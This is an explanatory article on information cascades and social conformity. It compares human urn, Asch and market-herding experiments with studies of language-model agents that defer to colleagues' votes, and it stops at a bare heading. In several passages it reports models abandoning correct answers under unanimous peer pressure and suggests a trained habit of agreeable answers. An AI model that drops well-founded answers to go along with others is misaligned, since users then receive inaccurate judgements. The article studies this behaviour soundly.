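# Whether language-model agents follow private information or social conventions in multi-agent games

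## What it means to follow one's own information or a convention

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model used to carry out a task. Another program describes the situation to the model in words, the model replies with a choice or a message, and the program carries out the choice and describes what happened. When several agents share a task, the text each one receives usually contains both private and social information. Private information is evidence that only that agent has, such as a symptom in a patient's file, a clue about a crime, or the agent's own reading of a question. Social information is what the agent learns from the choices, answers or messages of others.

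An agent's private information can conflict with what others have chosen. If the agent makes the same choice as the others anyway, it defers to them. For example, an agent whose patient file suggests appendicitis defers if it adopts a different diagnosis because three colleagues have made it. Psychologists have studied deference in people since the early 1950s and economists since the 1990s. Since about 2023, researchers have run adapted versions of the same experiments on language models. The psychologists mostly worried that people abandon what they can plainly see, while the economists worried that following others can be reasonable for each person but bad for the group. Still, an agent sometimes ought to defer, and basic probability theory is enough to tell when.

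### Two urns and a queue of players

The standard experiment in economics uses two urns. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* for every ball marked *b*, and urn B holds the reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn and doesn't tell the players which one it is. Players take turns drawing a ball from it in private and putting it back. The ball's mark matches the urn two times in three. After drawing, each player announces a guess about the urn, and a correct guess earns a fixed prize. Players hear the earlier guesses but don't see the earlier draws.

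The first player knows only their own draw and guesses to match it, so the others can infer the draw from the guess. If the first player guesses A and the second draws *a*, the second also guesses A. If the second draws *b*, there is one draw each way and the odds are even. We assume for now that a player facing even odds follows their own draw, so two guesses of A reveal two draws of *a*.

Now the third player draws *b*. An *a* is twice as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, so by Bayes' rule each *a* doubles the odds on A, and each *b* halves them. Starting from even odds:

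odds on A = 1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or a probability of 2/3.

The third player should guess A, against their own draw. They would also have guessed A after drawing an *a*, so their guess doesn't reveal what they drew. The fourth player therefore has the same evidence the third had, two earlier draws of *a* plus one draw of their own, and should also guess A. The same reasoning applies to every later player, so even fifty unanimous guesses would be based on only the first two draws. This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which each agent does the same thing regardless of its private information.

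How often does the queue settle on the wrong urn? The first two guesses are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they split, the two draws cancel, and the third player starts afresh as if they were the first. Splits only postpone the outcome, so right cascades outnumber wrong ones by four to one, and the queue ends up wrong one time in five. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give the general formula. If *q* is the chance that a draw is right and *β* the chance that a player facing even odds follows their own draw, the chance of a wrong cascade is

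(1 − *q*)(1 − *βq*) / (1 − 2*βq*(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 2/3 and *β* = 1, this is 1/5. If players at even odds toss a coin instead (*β* = ½), it rises to 2/7. The third player's confidence in A also drops from 2/3 to 5/9, because the second guess is weaker evidence, but deferring is still the better choice.

The queue is wrong one time in five, compared with one time in three for a player guessing alone. If five players shared their draws and went with the majority, they would be wrong 21% of the time, and twenty-one players would be wrong less than 6% of the time. A queue of any length therefore does only about as well as five players who share their draws. Even though every player reasons correctly, nearly all the evidence in a long queue goes unused.

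Anderson and Holt ran this game in 1997 with groups of six and found cascades. But Goeree and colleagues point out that when a player's draw contradicted a cascade, the player followed the draw more than a quarter of the time. In their own experiments, with queues of 20 and 40, this departure from the theory was much stronger. A cascade formed in all 322 sequences but lasted to the end in only 25. Players who broke a cascade held a contradicting draw 84% of the time, so a break gave later players useful information. When a cascade reversed, it more often switched from the wrong urn to the right one than from the right urn to the wrong one.

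People in these games tend to favour their own evidence. In Huck and Oechssler's *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999), the rule "follow your own signal" fitted the data much better than Bayesian updating did. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player deferred to others only once the odds against their own signal passed 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified deferring. That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012) redid the analysis with the true reliability of the signals in place of Weizsäcker's estimates of it. In the new analysis, players made the better choice 60% of the time when deferring was best, up from 44%, and 92% of the time when their own signal was the better guide. Even when they should have deferred,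 they collected 87% of the available earnings. The tendency is therefore real but costs players little, and it reveals private signals that a cascade would have hidden.

### When agreement itself pays

A player's reward in the urn game does not depend on what the others guess, which is unrealistic for a lot of joint work. Two agents writing two halves of one program need to use the same name for the same thing, and a second-best name they agree on works better than two good names they don't share. A reward for making the same choice as a partner or group is called a coordination payoff, and it can make matching the others a better choice than following one's own information.

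Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B, which start out equally likely to be right. Its private signal favours B and is 70% reliable. Its partner, whose judgement is 60% reliable and whose errors are independent of the agent's, has already chosen A. The odds on B are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.56, or a probability of about 0.61.

If the agent earns 1 for being right and nothing otherwise, it should choose B, which has an expected payoff of 0.61 against 0.39 for A. If it also earns an extra amount *c* for matching its partner, choosing B still yields 0.61, since that rules out a match, but choosing A yields 0.39 + *c*. The agent then does better by choosing A once *c* exceeds 0.61 − 0.39, or about 0.22. Its information about the world has not changed, so if asked for its honest estimate, it should still say that B is 61% likely.

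The partner's reliability can also change which option the agent should choose. If the partner is right 80% of the time, the probability of B falls to 0.37, and the agent should choose A even without a bonus.

| What the agent faces, with its own signal for B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Choosing A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 60% reliable, agreement pays nothing | 0.39 | 0.61 | an error |
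| Partner 60% reliable, agreement pays 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.61 | sound coordination |
| Partner 80% reliable, agreement pays nothing | 0.63 | 0.37 | sound inference |

The agent does the same thing in all three rows, so an observer who sees only that it dropped its own evidence and copied its partner cannot tell whether it did well. The observer also needs to know the payoffs, how reliable each source is and, if there is more than one partner, whether the partners judged independently. If three partners who are each 60% reliable reach A independently, the chance of B falls to 41%, but if two of them copied the first, it stays at 61%.

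At the far end of this scale, agents are rewarded only for agreeing. No option is right in itself, so agents can't have private information about which one is. If the group reaches agreement, it has formed a convention, a regular way of acting that each member follows because the others do. Driving on the left is the usual example. In naming games, agents earn points only for giving an object the same name, and any name will do.

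A convention and an information cascade can look the same from outside, since both are long runs of matching choices. In an urn experiment, showing everyone the urn's contents would end a wrong cascade at once. A convention has no hidden correct answer to reveal. A driver in a country that drives on the left should still keep left, even if convinced that the right would have been better for the whole country, because the other drivers will keep left.

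Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, showed how much payoffs matter by running the same game of private draws and public guesses under three pay rules. When players earned money for their own correct guesses, cascades appeared as they had for Anderson and Holt. Cascades became much rarer when players earned money if the majority of the group was right. This makes sense because a player who announces a contradicting draw may guess wrong but gives the group more evidence. When players earned more for matching the majority than for being correct, substantial cascades returned. A run of identical guesses under this last rule is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought the others were right, much weaker than when players are paid for their own correct guesses.

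### Two reasons for going along

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for deference, following Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is following others because their choices are evidence about the truth, as the third urn player does. Normative influence is following others to fit in or avoid conflict, whatever the truth, as when a person laughs at a joke they did not understand. An agent that matches its partner because the rules award points for a match fits neither description very well, since it is neither learning from the partner nor trying to be liked.

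Solomon Asch's experiment made this distinction necessary. A student sat with six to eight accomplices of the experimenter, and each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People on their own made mistakes less than 1% of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 36.8% of the 123 students' answers on those rounds were wrong, though about a quarter of the students never gave in. A single opponent had hardly any effect (3.6% errors), but the error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities added little. When one other person answered truthfully, students made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

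The result has held up in replications. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They cite an older meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was also 25%.

Asch's interviews suggest that people gave in for different reasons, which the numbers alone cannot distinguish. Some students had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it.

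Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the reasons people conform. Each subject judged two series of Asch's lines, with a unanimous wrong majority in 24 rounds. Subjects made 7.08 errors on average when face to face with the accomplices and 5.92 when answering by push-button behind partitions. The partitions removed some of the pressure, but most of the errors remained, which they took as a sign that people were using the others' answers as information. The split is rough, because Deutsch and Gerard also admit that some subjects never grasped that they were anonymous. Subjects who first wrote their own answer on a sheet, signed it and knew that they would hand it in made only 1.38 errors on average behind the partitions.

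In another condition, their experiment offered theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. Errors rose to 12.47, about twice as many as without the prize, and nearly half of these subjects mentioned a sense of obligation to the group. Rewarding the group therefore does not by itself make people more independent, although Hung and Plott's players did become more independent when they were paid for the group's accuracy. The most likely explanation is that each urn player holds a draw that nobody else has seen and can help the group by revealing it, whereas everyone in the line experiment saw the same lines. A lone dissenter there had no new evidence to offer and could easily feel responsible for losing the others their tickets.

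It is unclear whether normative influence exists for a language model at all. Deutsch and Gerard remark in passing that a measuring or computing machine could influence a person's judgement, but that this influence could hardly be called normative; here, the machine is the one being influenced. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) point out that a model faces no embarrassment or loss of approval, so anything resembling conformity must come from patterns learned in training. They gave yes/no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, all since replaced by newer models, and added a line stating what a unanimous group had answered. The models followed "experts" much more readily than "friends" or "other LLMs", although every group was designed to be right half the time on average.

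The models had no way to know that the expert labels were meaningless. Given the prompt, nine domain experts all answering NO was a good reason to answer NO, and a person who trusted the prompt would do the same. The models' choice was therefore not clearly irrational. The finding is compatible with informational influence based on a false premise, or with a trained habit of going along with whatever answer the prompt seems to point to.

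*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) offers a better candidate for norm-following without evidence. Its eight models conformed to a stated workplace norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no consistent difference between a norm presented as an executive order and one that a few people had mentioned casually. An agent weighing evidence, or even the consequences of disobedience, should respond differently to the two. But much of a model's training teaches it to follow the instructions in its prompt, which would produce the same result. For models, "normative" is therefore best read as describing behaviour that the evidence does not justify, without implying a cause.

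### Three ways to measure it

**Decision weight.** This measure says how strongly an agent counts a piece of evidence, where 1 is what Bayes' rule prescribes. It is easiest to see with the logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds up instead of multiplying:

log odds of choosing A = *w*₁ × (own evidence for A) + *w*₂ × (others' evidence for A).

Each urn draw adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total if it is *a* and subtracts the same amount if it is *b*. With both weights at 1, the third player's total is −0.69 + 1.39 = 0.69, which corresponds to the earlier odds of 2 to 1. The total is zero, favoring neither option, if the player doubles the weight on their own draw (*w*₁ = 2) or halves the weight on the others. Researchers estimate the weights by varying the evidence over many trials and fitting the equation to the agent's choices or stated confidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of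 LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did this for nine models and interpreted excess weight on colleagues' votes as "normative-like".

A weight of 1.5 shows that the agent trusted the votes more than their stated reliability justified, but it doesn't show why. An agent that assumed the experts were more reliable than stated would produce the same weight. The measure also depends on knowing which votes are independent. In a cascade, the third guess adds no information, so a rational fourth player gives it no weight. An analyst who expected a weight of 1 on every vote would wrongly conclude that this player was ignoring the other players. If players are rewarded for agreeing, a high weight on a partner's choice may have nothing to do with belief.

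The **conformity rate**, a measure from psychology, is how often an agent switches to its peers' wrong answer on questions it answers correctly alone. It is easy to collect because it needs no probabilities, and it can be compared with results from people. For instance, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) shows a model the same wrong answer from seven unanimous peers and compares the result with a figure of about 32% from Asch's 1951 work. The comparison is loose because Asch's students could see the right answer and were almost never wrong alone. A model may get a hard quiz question right while being only slightly more confident in that answer than in the next one, in which case seven dissenting peers are a good reason to switch.

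The rate also counts only harmful revisions, so an agent that ignores its peers scores zero, the best possible score, even on questions where they could have corrected it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) therefore records beneficial and harmful revisions separately and tests whether following peers improved the answers.

A model that adopts its peers' wrong answer may be responding to the repeated text rather than to the peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested this by removing the peers from the prompt and leaving only the repeated wrong answer. Across six open-weight models and seven sets of questions, the models abandoned a correct answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when they were just asked the question again. Only the increase above 66.5% when the answer is attributed to a named group can count as a response to the group. A plain conformity rate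 combines the effects of the text and the group, which is a serious problem for any study that lacks this control.

**Distance from an independent baseline** is how far a model's choices move once it sees the other agents, compared with what it chooses when it sees nothing of them. It is the only one of these measures that can establish herding, which means moving towards the majority's choice and away from what one would choose alone. The baseline matters more for models than for people because ten copies of one model will often give the same answer to a question without any contact, and a researcher who saw only those answers could mistake shared training for social influence.

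A model may change its answer from one attempt to the next for no social reason, as the 10.3% shows, so the baseline needs a plain repeat of the question as well as a solo answer. The solo answer should preferably come from a separate conversation, because an agent that can see its own earlier answer may hold out longer, if Deutsch and Gerard's signed sheets are any guide. An agent can also keep its choice while becoming less confident in it. Bajaj and Tiganj measured such changes in one of their models, Llama 3.3 70B, by reading the probabilities it assigned to YES and NO, which shifted further towards the group's answer as the group grew.

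The distance between an agent's choice and its baseline, the choice it would make alone, does not measure whether the agent was right to move. The third urn player would have guessed B alone but guesses A after seeing the earlier guesses. This is the largest move possible, and the player is right to make it. Where only agreement pays, the baseline is just the option each agent would have started from, and an agent that stuck to it after everyone else had settled on another would earn nothing.

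## Diagnosis, legal and investment decisions after seeing colleagues' votes

With little change, the urn game can become a medical consultation in which a symptom replaces the ball and colleagues' diagnoses replace the earlier guesses. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B on this version and two similar ones. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

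In the medical task, the model played a clinician on a panel of equally experienced clinicians. Before any evidence, the patient was equally likely to have appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. The model saw one symptom, which pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time. It then saw the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, each labelled as a human or an AI and each right 66.7% of the time when judging alone. After reasoning step by step, it gave its own diagnosis and a confidence between 50 and 100. In the legal task, the model played a defence lawyer choosing between acquittal and conviction, and both the lawyer's evidence and the colleagues were 55% reliable. In the investment task, it played an analyst who classified start-ups as venture capital or conservative investments, using information that was 70% reliable. Each model completed the 52 trials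 in each task three times.

The models usually picked the option that the evidence favoured. Their lowest rate was 85.4%, in investment trials where the evidence made one option 70% likely. With stronger evidence, the rate was at least 98.6% in every task. Students did somewhat worse in the experiments the method came from, reported in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016). They picked the likelier option 86.9% of the time in an urn version and 92.0% in a medical version. The models' oddities appeared mainly in their stated confidence.

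### From stated confidence to decision weights

Schöbel and colleagues fitted the log-odds equation for decision weights but forced its two weights to add up to 2, so their version can show which source a person favours but not whether the person underrates both. The nine-model study dropped this restriction and gave human and AI colleagues separate weights:

log odds of acquittal = bias + *w*(own) × own signal + *w*(human) × human votes + *w*(AI) × AI votes.

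As with the urn draws, each signal or vote adds or subtracts a fixed amount: ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, in the legal task, 0.69 in the medical task and 0.85 in the investment task. The left-hand side of the regression is the log odds of the model's stated confidence, so 61% confidence in acquittal becomes ln(0.61/0.39), or 0.45. The regression finds the weights that best fit all the answers. It must use stated confidence because an option that a model picks every time has infinite log odds. The weights therefore describe the models' stated confidence, and only indirectly their choices.

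| Task | Stated reliability | Weight on own signal | Weight on human / AI votes | Own signal treated as | A vote treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 / 1.56 | 54% reliable | 58% reliable |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 60% reliable | 61% reliable |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 67% reliable | 65% reliable |

The models underweighted all the information they had in the medical and investment tasks. In the legal task, they overweighted their colleagues' votes by more than half and still underweighted their own evidence. The last two columns convert the weights into the reliability that a perfectly Bayesian agent would have to assume to give the same answers. A weight of 1.55 is equivalent to treating a colleague who is 55% reliable as only slightly more reliable, at 58%. With evidence this weak, a small error in probability makes a large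 error in the weight, so a model that rounds 55% up to 60% doubles the weight.

The regression weights for the medical task are probably too low. When a symptom and one colleague agree, weights of 0.57 and 0.66 imply a confidence of 70%. Bayes' rule gives 80%, and the reported average confidence for evidence of this strength is 76.6%. In the other tasks, the confidence implied by the weights is within two percentage points of the reported average. The models did underrate the medical evidence, but by less than the regression suggests.

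### When overweighting can change a choice

Suppose the lawyer's own evidence favours acquittal and two colleagues vote for conviction. Counting log odds in favour of conviction, Bayes' rule gives

−0.20 + (2 × 0.20) = 0.20, or a 55% chance of conviction.

With the models' weights, the sum is

−(0.81 × 0.20) + (2 × 1.55 × 0.20) = 0.46, or a 61% chance of conviction.

The lawyer should choose conviction either way, and the extra weight only adds six points of unjustified confidence. If each colleague judged independently, the other combinations give the following results.

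| Colleagues' votes, with own evidence for acquittal | Chance of conviction by Bayes' rule | With the models' weights | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for conviction | 50% | 54% | breaks a tie |
| One for each | 45% | 46% | none |
| Two for conviction | 55% | 61% | none |
| Two for conviction, one for acquittal | 50% | 54% | breaks a tie |
| Three for conviction | 60% | 68% | none |

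This holds for any amount of extra weight on the votes. Because every source is equally reliable, Bayes' rule reduces to counting. If the colleagues' votes are evenly split, the agent's own signal decides. If one side leads by two or more votes, the agent should follow it, and extra weight on the votes reinforces that choice. Extra weight can change the decision only when the colleagues lead by exactly one vote against the agent's own signal, in which case the evidence is tied. Overweighting one's own signal is riskier, since an agent that gives it more than twice the weight of a vote will wrongly follow it against a two-vote lead. None of the average weights are close to that threshold.

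The result depends on equal reliability, though. If the lawyer has 70% reliable evidence for acquittal and three colleagues who are each 55% reliable vote for conviction, Bayes' rule still favours acquittal, at 56%. If the legal weights carried over here, the lawyer would put acquittal at 44% and make the wrong choice. Real panels often mix strong and weak evidence, but the experiment does not test this situation, where the bias would do the most damage.

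In the tied trials, models followed their own signal 40% of the time in the legal task, 54% in the medical task and 61% in the investment task. Both options are equally likely to be right in a tie, so neither choice is an error, but later agents learn less from a choice that did not follow the signal. By Goeree and colleagues' formula, a queue of agents whose signals are right 55% of the time ends in a wrong cascade 40% of the time if they always follow their own signal in a tie, and 44% of the time if they do so in only 40% of ties.

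### Does uncertainty bring on normative influence?

The researchers attribute the legal result to uncertainty. They suggest that models weigh information cautiously when it is reliable and follow the crowd when it is poor, as people under social pressure do. They leave open where this "normative-like" behaviour comes from. It might be a pattern copied from human text or a habit of agreeable answers rewarded by training with human ratings.

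But only lawyers had 55% evidence and only investment analysts had 70% evidence, so the change in behaviour could be due to the legal scenario rather than to uncertainty. This is a serious concern because the scenario alone can have a large effect. Schöbel and colleagues gave two groups of students the same tied problems with the same two-in-three reliability, described to one group as urns and to the other as diagnoses. Students followed their own signal in 79.9% of ties with urns, but in only 57% with diagnoses when all their colleagues were of equal rank. That 23-point drop, with reliability unchanged, is about as large as the 21-point gap between the models' investment and legal ties.

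Even if reliability is the cause, the effect need not be social. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people one signal at a time, with no colleagues involved, and varied its reliability. People overweighted signals that were less than 60% reliable and underweighted those that were at least 67% reliable, with the switch at about 64%. Augenblick et al. favour the explanation that people perceive a signal's strength only roughly and so pull their estimate of it towards a middling value. Their fitted curve gives weights of 1.29 for a 55% signal, 0.96 for 66.7% and 0.92 for 70%. The models' weights on votes also fall as reliability rises, but more steeply.

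Language models also underweight evidence when no colleagues are involved. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested changed its probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires after reading a new piece of evidence, although larger models were more consistent with the rule. The caution in the medical and investment tasks may just be this general tendency.

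Neither account explains the gap within the legal task. If models exaggerate weak evidence, they should have exaggerated their own as well, yet they gave it a weight of 0.81. They gave more weight to a vote than to an equally reliable fact about the case. Social pressure may be the reason, or the models may not have used the stated reliabilities. An experienced lawyer who is right 55% of the time is barely better than chance, and a model trained on a great deal of text about lawyers might well treat one as more reliable than that. "Lack of direct evidence" is a vague clue that a model could easily discount. Deference for these reasons would be informational.

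It is also somewhat unclear how the models should have interpreted a third vote. The study's strongest category of evidence is worth three signals, although a model could see four, counting its own. That fits a queue in which the third colleague simply followed the first two. If the regression counts votes in this way, a model that treated three votes as three independent opinions would seem to overweight them. This could have inflated the weight on votes in the legal task, but it can't explain why that task differed from the other two, because the same would happen in all three.

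The claim that all nine models shared the pattern is also weaker than it looks. It rests on the finding that the models did not differ in the bias term, which measures a general leaning towards one of the two options. Models with the same bias can still weigh votes very differently. The regression used a separate bias for each model but one set of weights for all of them, so it could not have detected differences in how they weighed votes.

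A proper test would vary reliability within a single story. To provide evidence about motive, it would also have to vary something that matters for approval but not for accuracy. Schöbel and colleagues met this second requirement in their medical version, where some of the earlier diagnoses came from the medical director, whose stated accuracy was the same as everyone else's. The students gave the director's diagnoses a weight of 1.12 and their peers' diagnoses a weight of 0.85. When the director contradicted them in a tied case, they followed their own evidence only 39% of the time. But students would behave the same way if they suspected that directors were better doctors than the instructions indicated.

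### Human and AI colleagues

In the nine-model study, the closest equivalent to the medical director is the label that marks a colleague as human or AI. The researchers expected human votes to count for more, partly because earlier work had found that GPT-4 shared money more generously with humans than with AI agents. But the models gave human and AI votes nearly equal weight, with a difference of at most 0.005 in all three tasks.

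The models in the legal task deferred to AI colleagues exactly as much as to human ones, and the researchers accept that this favours a statistical habit over anything like group loyalty. It also counts against the normative reading, because an agent looking for approval should care more about the approval of people. People themselves seem to care more about it. ART-AI's *Elsa Zhong* page, from a British doctoral training centre, summarises an experiment in which human and AI teammates influenced people about equally as sources of information, while normative influence was stronger in human teams.

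The preference for experts that Bajaj and Tiganj found is consistent with this result if models use labels to guess at reliability when nobody has told them what it is. When nine unanimous sources gave the wrong answer to a reading question, their models went along with it 36.5% of the time if the sources were human experts and 16.0% if they were language models. The models followed friends no more often than they followed language models, so being human was not what mattered. The prompts gave no accuracy figures, so the label was the only clue to who was likely to be right. In the nine-model study, every colleague was a professional with a stated accuracy, and the label had no additional effect.

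### A model that gives way too easily to contrary evidence

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite bias. Its agents decide one after another whether to buy a car that is either good or bad. Each sees the earlier decisions and a private message from an adviser. A Bayesian buyer whose message is 70% reliable should follow it if the earlier decisions put the chance of a good car between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, a cascade begins. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves a similar result for language-model agents, assuming they update as Bayesians.

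To see whether a real model does this, Arghal and colleagues gave EXAONE Deep 32B, an open reasoning model from the Korean company LG, a prior probability that the car was good, followed by a new signal, and asked for its revised belief. The model changed its belief too little when the signal agreed with the prior and too much when the signal contradicted it. It therefore needed a stronger public belief than a Bayesian would before it ignored its own information and joined a cascade. In one simulated sequence with a bad car, the agents' belief that it was good fell much more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribed, because occasional favourable messages raised it again. The model's choices matched its stated beliefs. It bought when its stated belief was above 50%, and when offered a bet on the car's quality, it accepted prices below that belief and refused prices above it.

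People show a similar asymmetry, but only when the earlier information comes from someone else. In *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018) asked subjects for an estimate after they saw a predecessor's choice, and for another after they received their own signal. Subjects gave the signal its proper weight when it confirmed their first estimate and too much weight when it contradicted it. The asymmetry disappeared when one person received both signals. De Filippis and colleagues conclude that a contrary signal makes people doubt the predecessor's competence. That explanation can't apply to the car test, where the prior was a number in the prompt and there was no predecessor.

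A simpler explanation is that EXAONE gives too little weight to its prior belief. With a prior of 80% and a message that is 70% reliable, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 90% if the message agrees and lowers it to 63% if it doesn't. An agent that weighs the message correctly but gives the prior only 0.6 of its proper weight ends up at 84% or 50%. Its belief therefore moves too little from 80% after agreement and too far after contradiction, even though it treats both messages the same way. It would also keep following its private signal instead of joining a cascade until the public belief passed 80%, rather than 70%.

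On this reading, much of the conflict with the nine-model study disappears. The medical and investment models also underweighted social information. In the investment task, where the signals were as reliable as the message in this example, the models gave more weight to their own evidence and usually followed it in a tie. Only the legal task gave the opposite result. Its 55% signals were weaker than any of the standard messages in the car simulations (60% to 90%), so the strength of the evidence could explain the difference. The comparison is rough because Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, which was not among the nine.

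The order in which models read the evidence may also matter. The nine models read their own signal before the votes, while the car buyers read the earlier decisions before the private message. If models favour whatever they read last, the lawyers should lean towards their colleagues' votes and the car buyers towards the private message, and both did. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) offers some support, because all of its models overreacted to new data when choosing successive batches of experiments, rather than sticking to what they had been told beforehand.

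Other recent work is evidence against a general preference for the latest item. In a simulated trial with a prosecution and a defence, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted strong earlier evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian early in a game but became smaller and less accurate as it went on. An agent in a long exchange could therefore look stubborn even if it handles a single question well. The investment analysts read their evidence in the same order as the lawyers but favoured their own signal. Swapping the order of signal and votes within one task, with the reliabilities unchanged, would show how much of the legal result is due to their order in the prompt.

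## A simulated stock market with private signals

In a market, unlike in an urn game or on a medical panel, joining the majority gets more expensive as more people do it, because their buying raises the asset's price. A trader can therefore think that the other traders are right and still have good reason to do the opposite.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment from Cipriani and Guarino's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2009), using language models in place of the original subjects, 32 finance professionals in London. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. A revised draft and a conference presentation from 2026 use the same four models and report the same main results, with some new simulations.

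### Why a moving price changes the logic

Each session has eight traders and eight rounds. A computer decides at random whether an asset is worth 0 or 100 lire, an invented currency. In every round, each trader states what they would do at the current price (buy, sell or nothing) if they received a good signal, and what they would do if they received a bad one. The computer then picks a trader who has not yet been picked, draws a signal that is right 70% of the time, and carries out the choice the trader stated for that signal. The others see the trade but not the signal. A buyer earns the asset's value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

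A program called the market maker takes the other side of every trade. It sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far, which is 50 at the start. If the first trader buys, the market maker infers a good signal and raises the price to 70. Suppose the second trader has a bad signal. With one signal each way, the asset is worth

100 × (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 50

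to this trader, who should sell at 70 for an expected profit of 20.

After two purchases, the price is 84. A trader with a bad signal still thinks the high value is more likely, but should sell, because a 70% chance of 100 is worth only 70. The third urn player, in the same position, should have followed the first two. The trader should not, because the price already includes the evidence from all earlier trades. A trader's valuation is therefore always above the price after a good signal and below it after a bad one, so traders should always follow their own signals. When they do, every trade reveals a signal and a cascade never starts.

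### When the price lags

In the second version, the market maker does not know whether there is news about the asset. The probability of news is 15%, and when there is news, the asset is worth 0 or 100 and 95% of traders receive a signal. Otherwise, the asset is worth 50 and everyone trades at random. The market maker therefore assumes that only 14% of trades (0.15 × 0.95) come from someone with a signal, and barely moves the price. But a trader with a signal knows that there is news, so they can learn much more from the earlier trades.

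The table follows from Hansen and Lee's formulas and assumes that earlier traders followed their signals.

| Purchases minus sales so far | Price if news is certain | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Price if news is uncertain | Value to a trader with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

When news is uncertain and purchases outnumber sales by two, even a trader with a bad signal should buy, because the asset is worth 69 to them and costs only 58. This is herding for profit, and it works the same way for sales. As in the urn game, further purchases add no information, so the asset's value to a trader with a bad signal stays at 69. The price keeps rising, however, and after three more purchases it exceeds that value and private signals matter again.

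### What people and models did

Because each trader stated a choice for both signals, the experimenters could see directly whether the signal made a difference.

| Choice | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, does nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
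| Same purchase or sale on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Does nothing on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models followed their signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades (the third row of the table) made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions. The paper gives around 20% for people, although this fits only the version in which the news is certain. In all of their cascades, the models went against the trend, buying after a run of sales or selling after a run of purchases.

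Herding explains little of the gap between people and models. People often chose not to trade, which the theory does not predict. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* reports that this made prices less informative. In the 2026 draft, Hansen and Lee estimate that people herded in only about 5% of decisions when news was certain and 6% when it was uncertain. With uncertain news, herding would have been profitable in about 40% of decisions, so people took roughly a tenth of their opportunities and the models took none. The estimates for people are rough because they rely on simulated trading histories. They show people trading against the trend in 2.4% of decisions when news was uncertain, whereas Cipriani and Guarino found that such trading disappeared.

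The models also differed widely from one another. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.7 did so 71% of the time, but Nova Pro (38%) and Claude 3.5 (37%) did so less often than people. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions instead of four, the models' average for certain news fell to 45% and trades against the trend rose to 20%, so the models followed their signals no more often than people had. This change is not very surprising, because each session consisted of eight copies of one model given the same price and history. Four sessions therefore provide much less independent evidence than the number of decisions suggests. The result for uncertain news changed less, and was 89% with ten sessions.

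### Ignoring what other trades reveal

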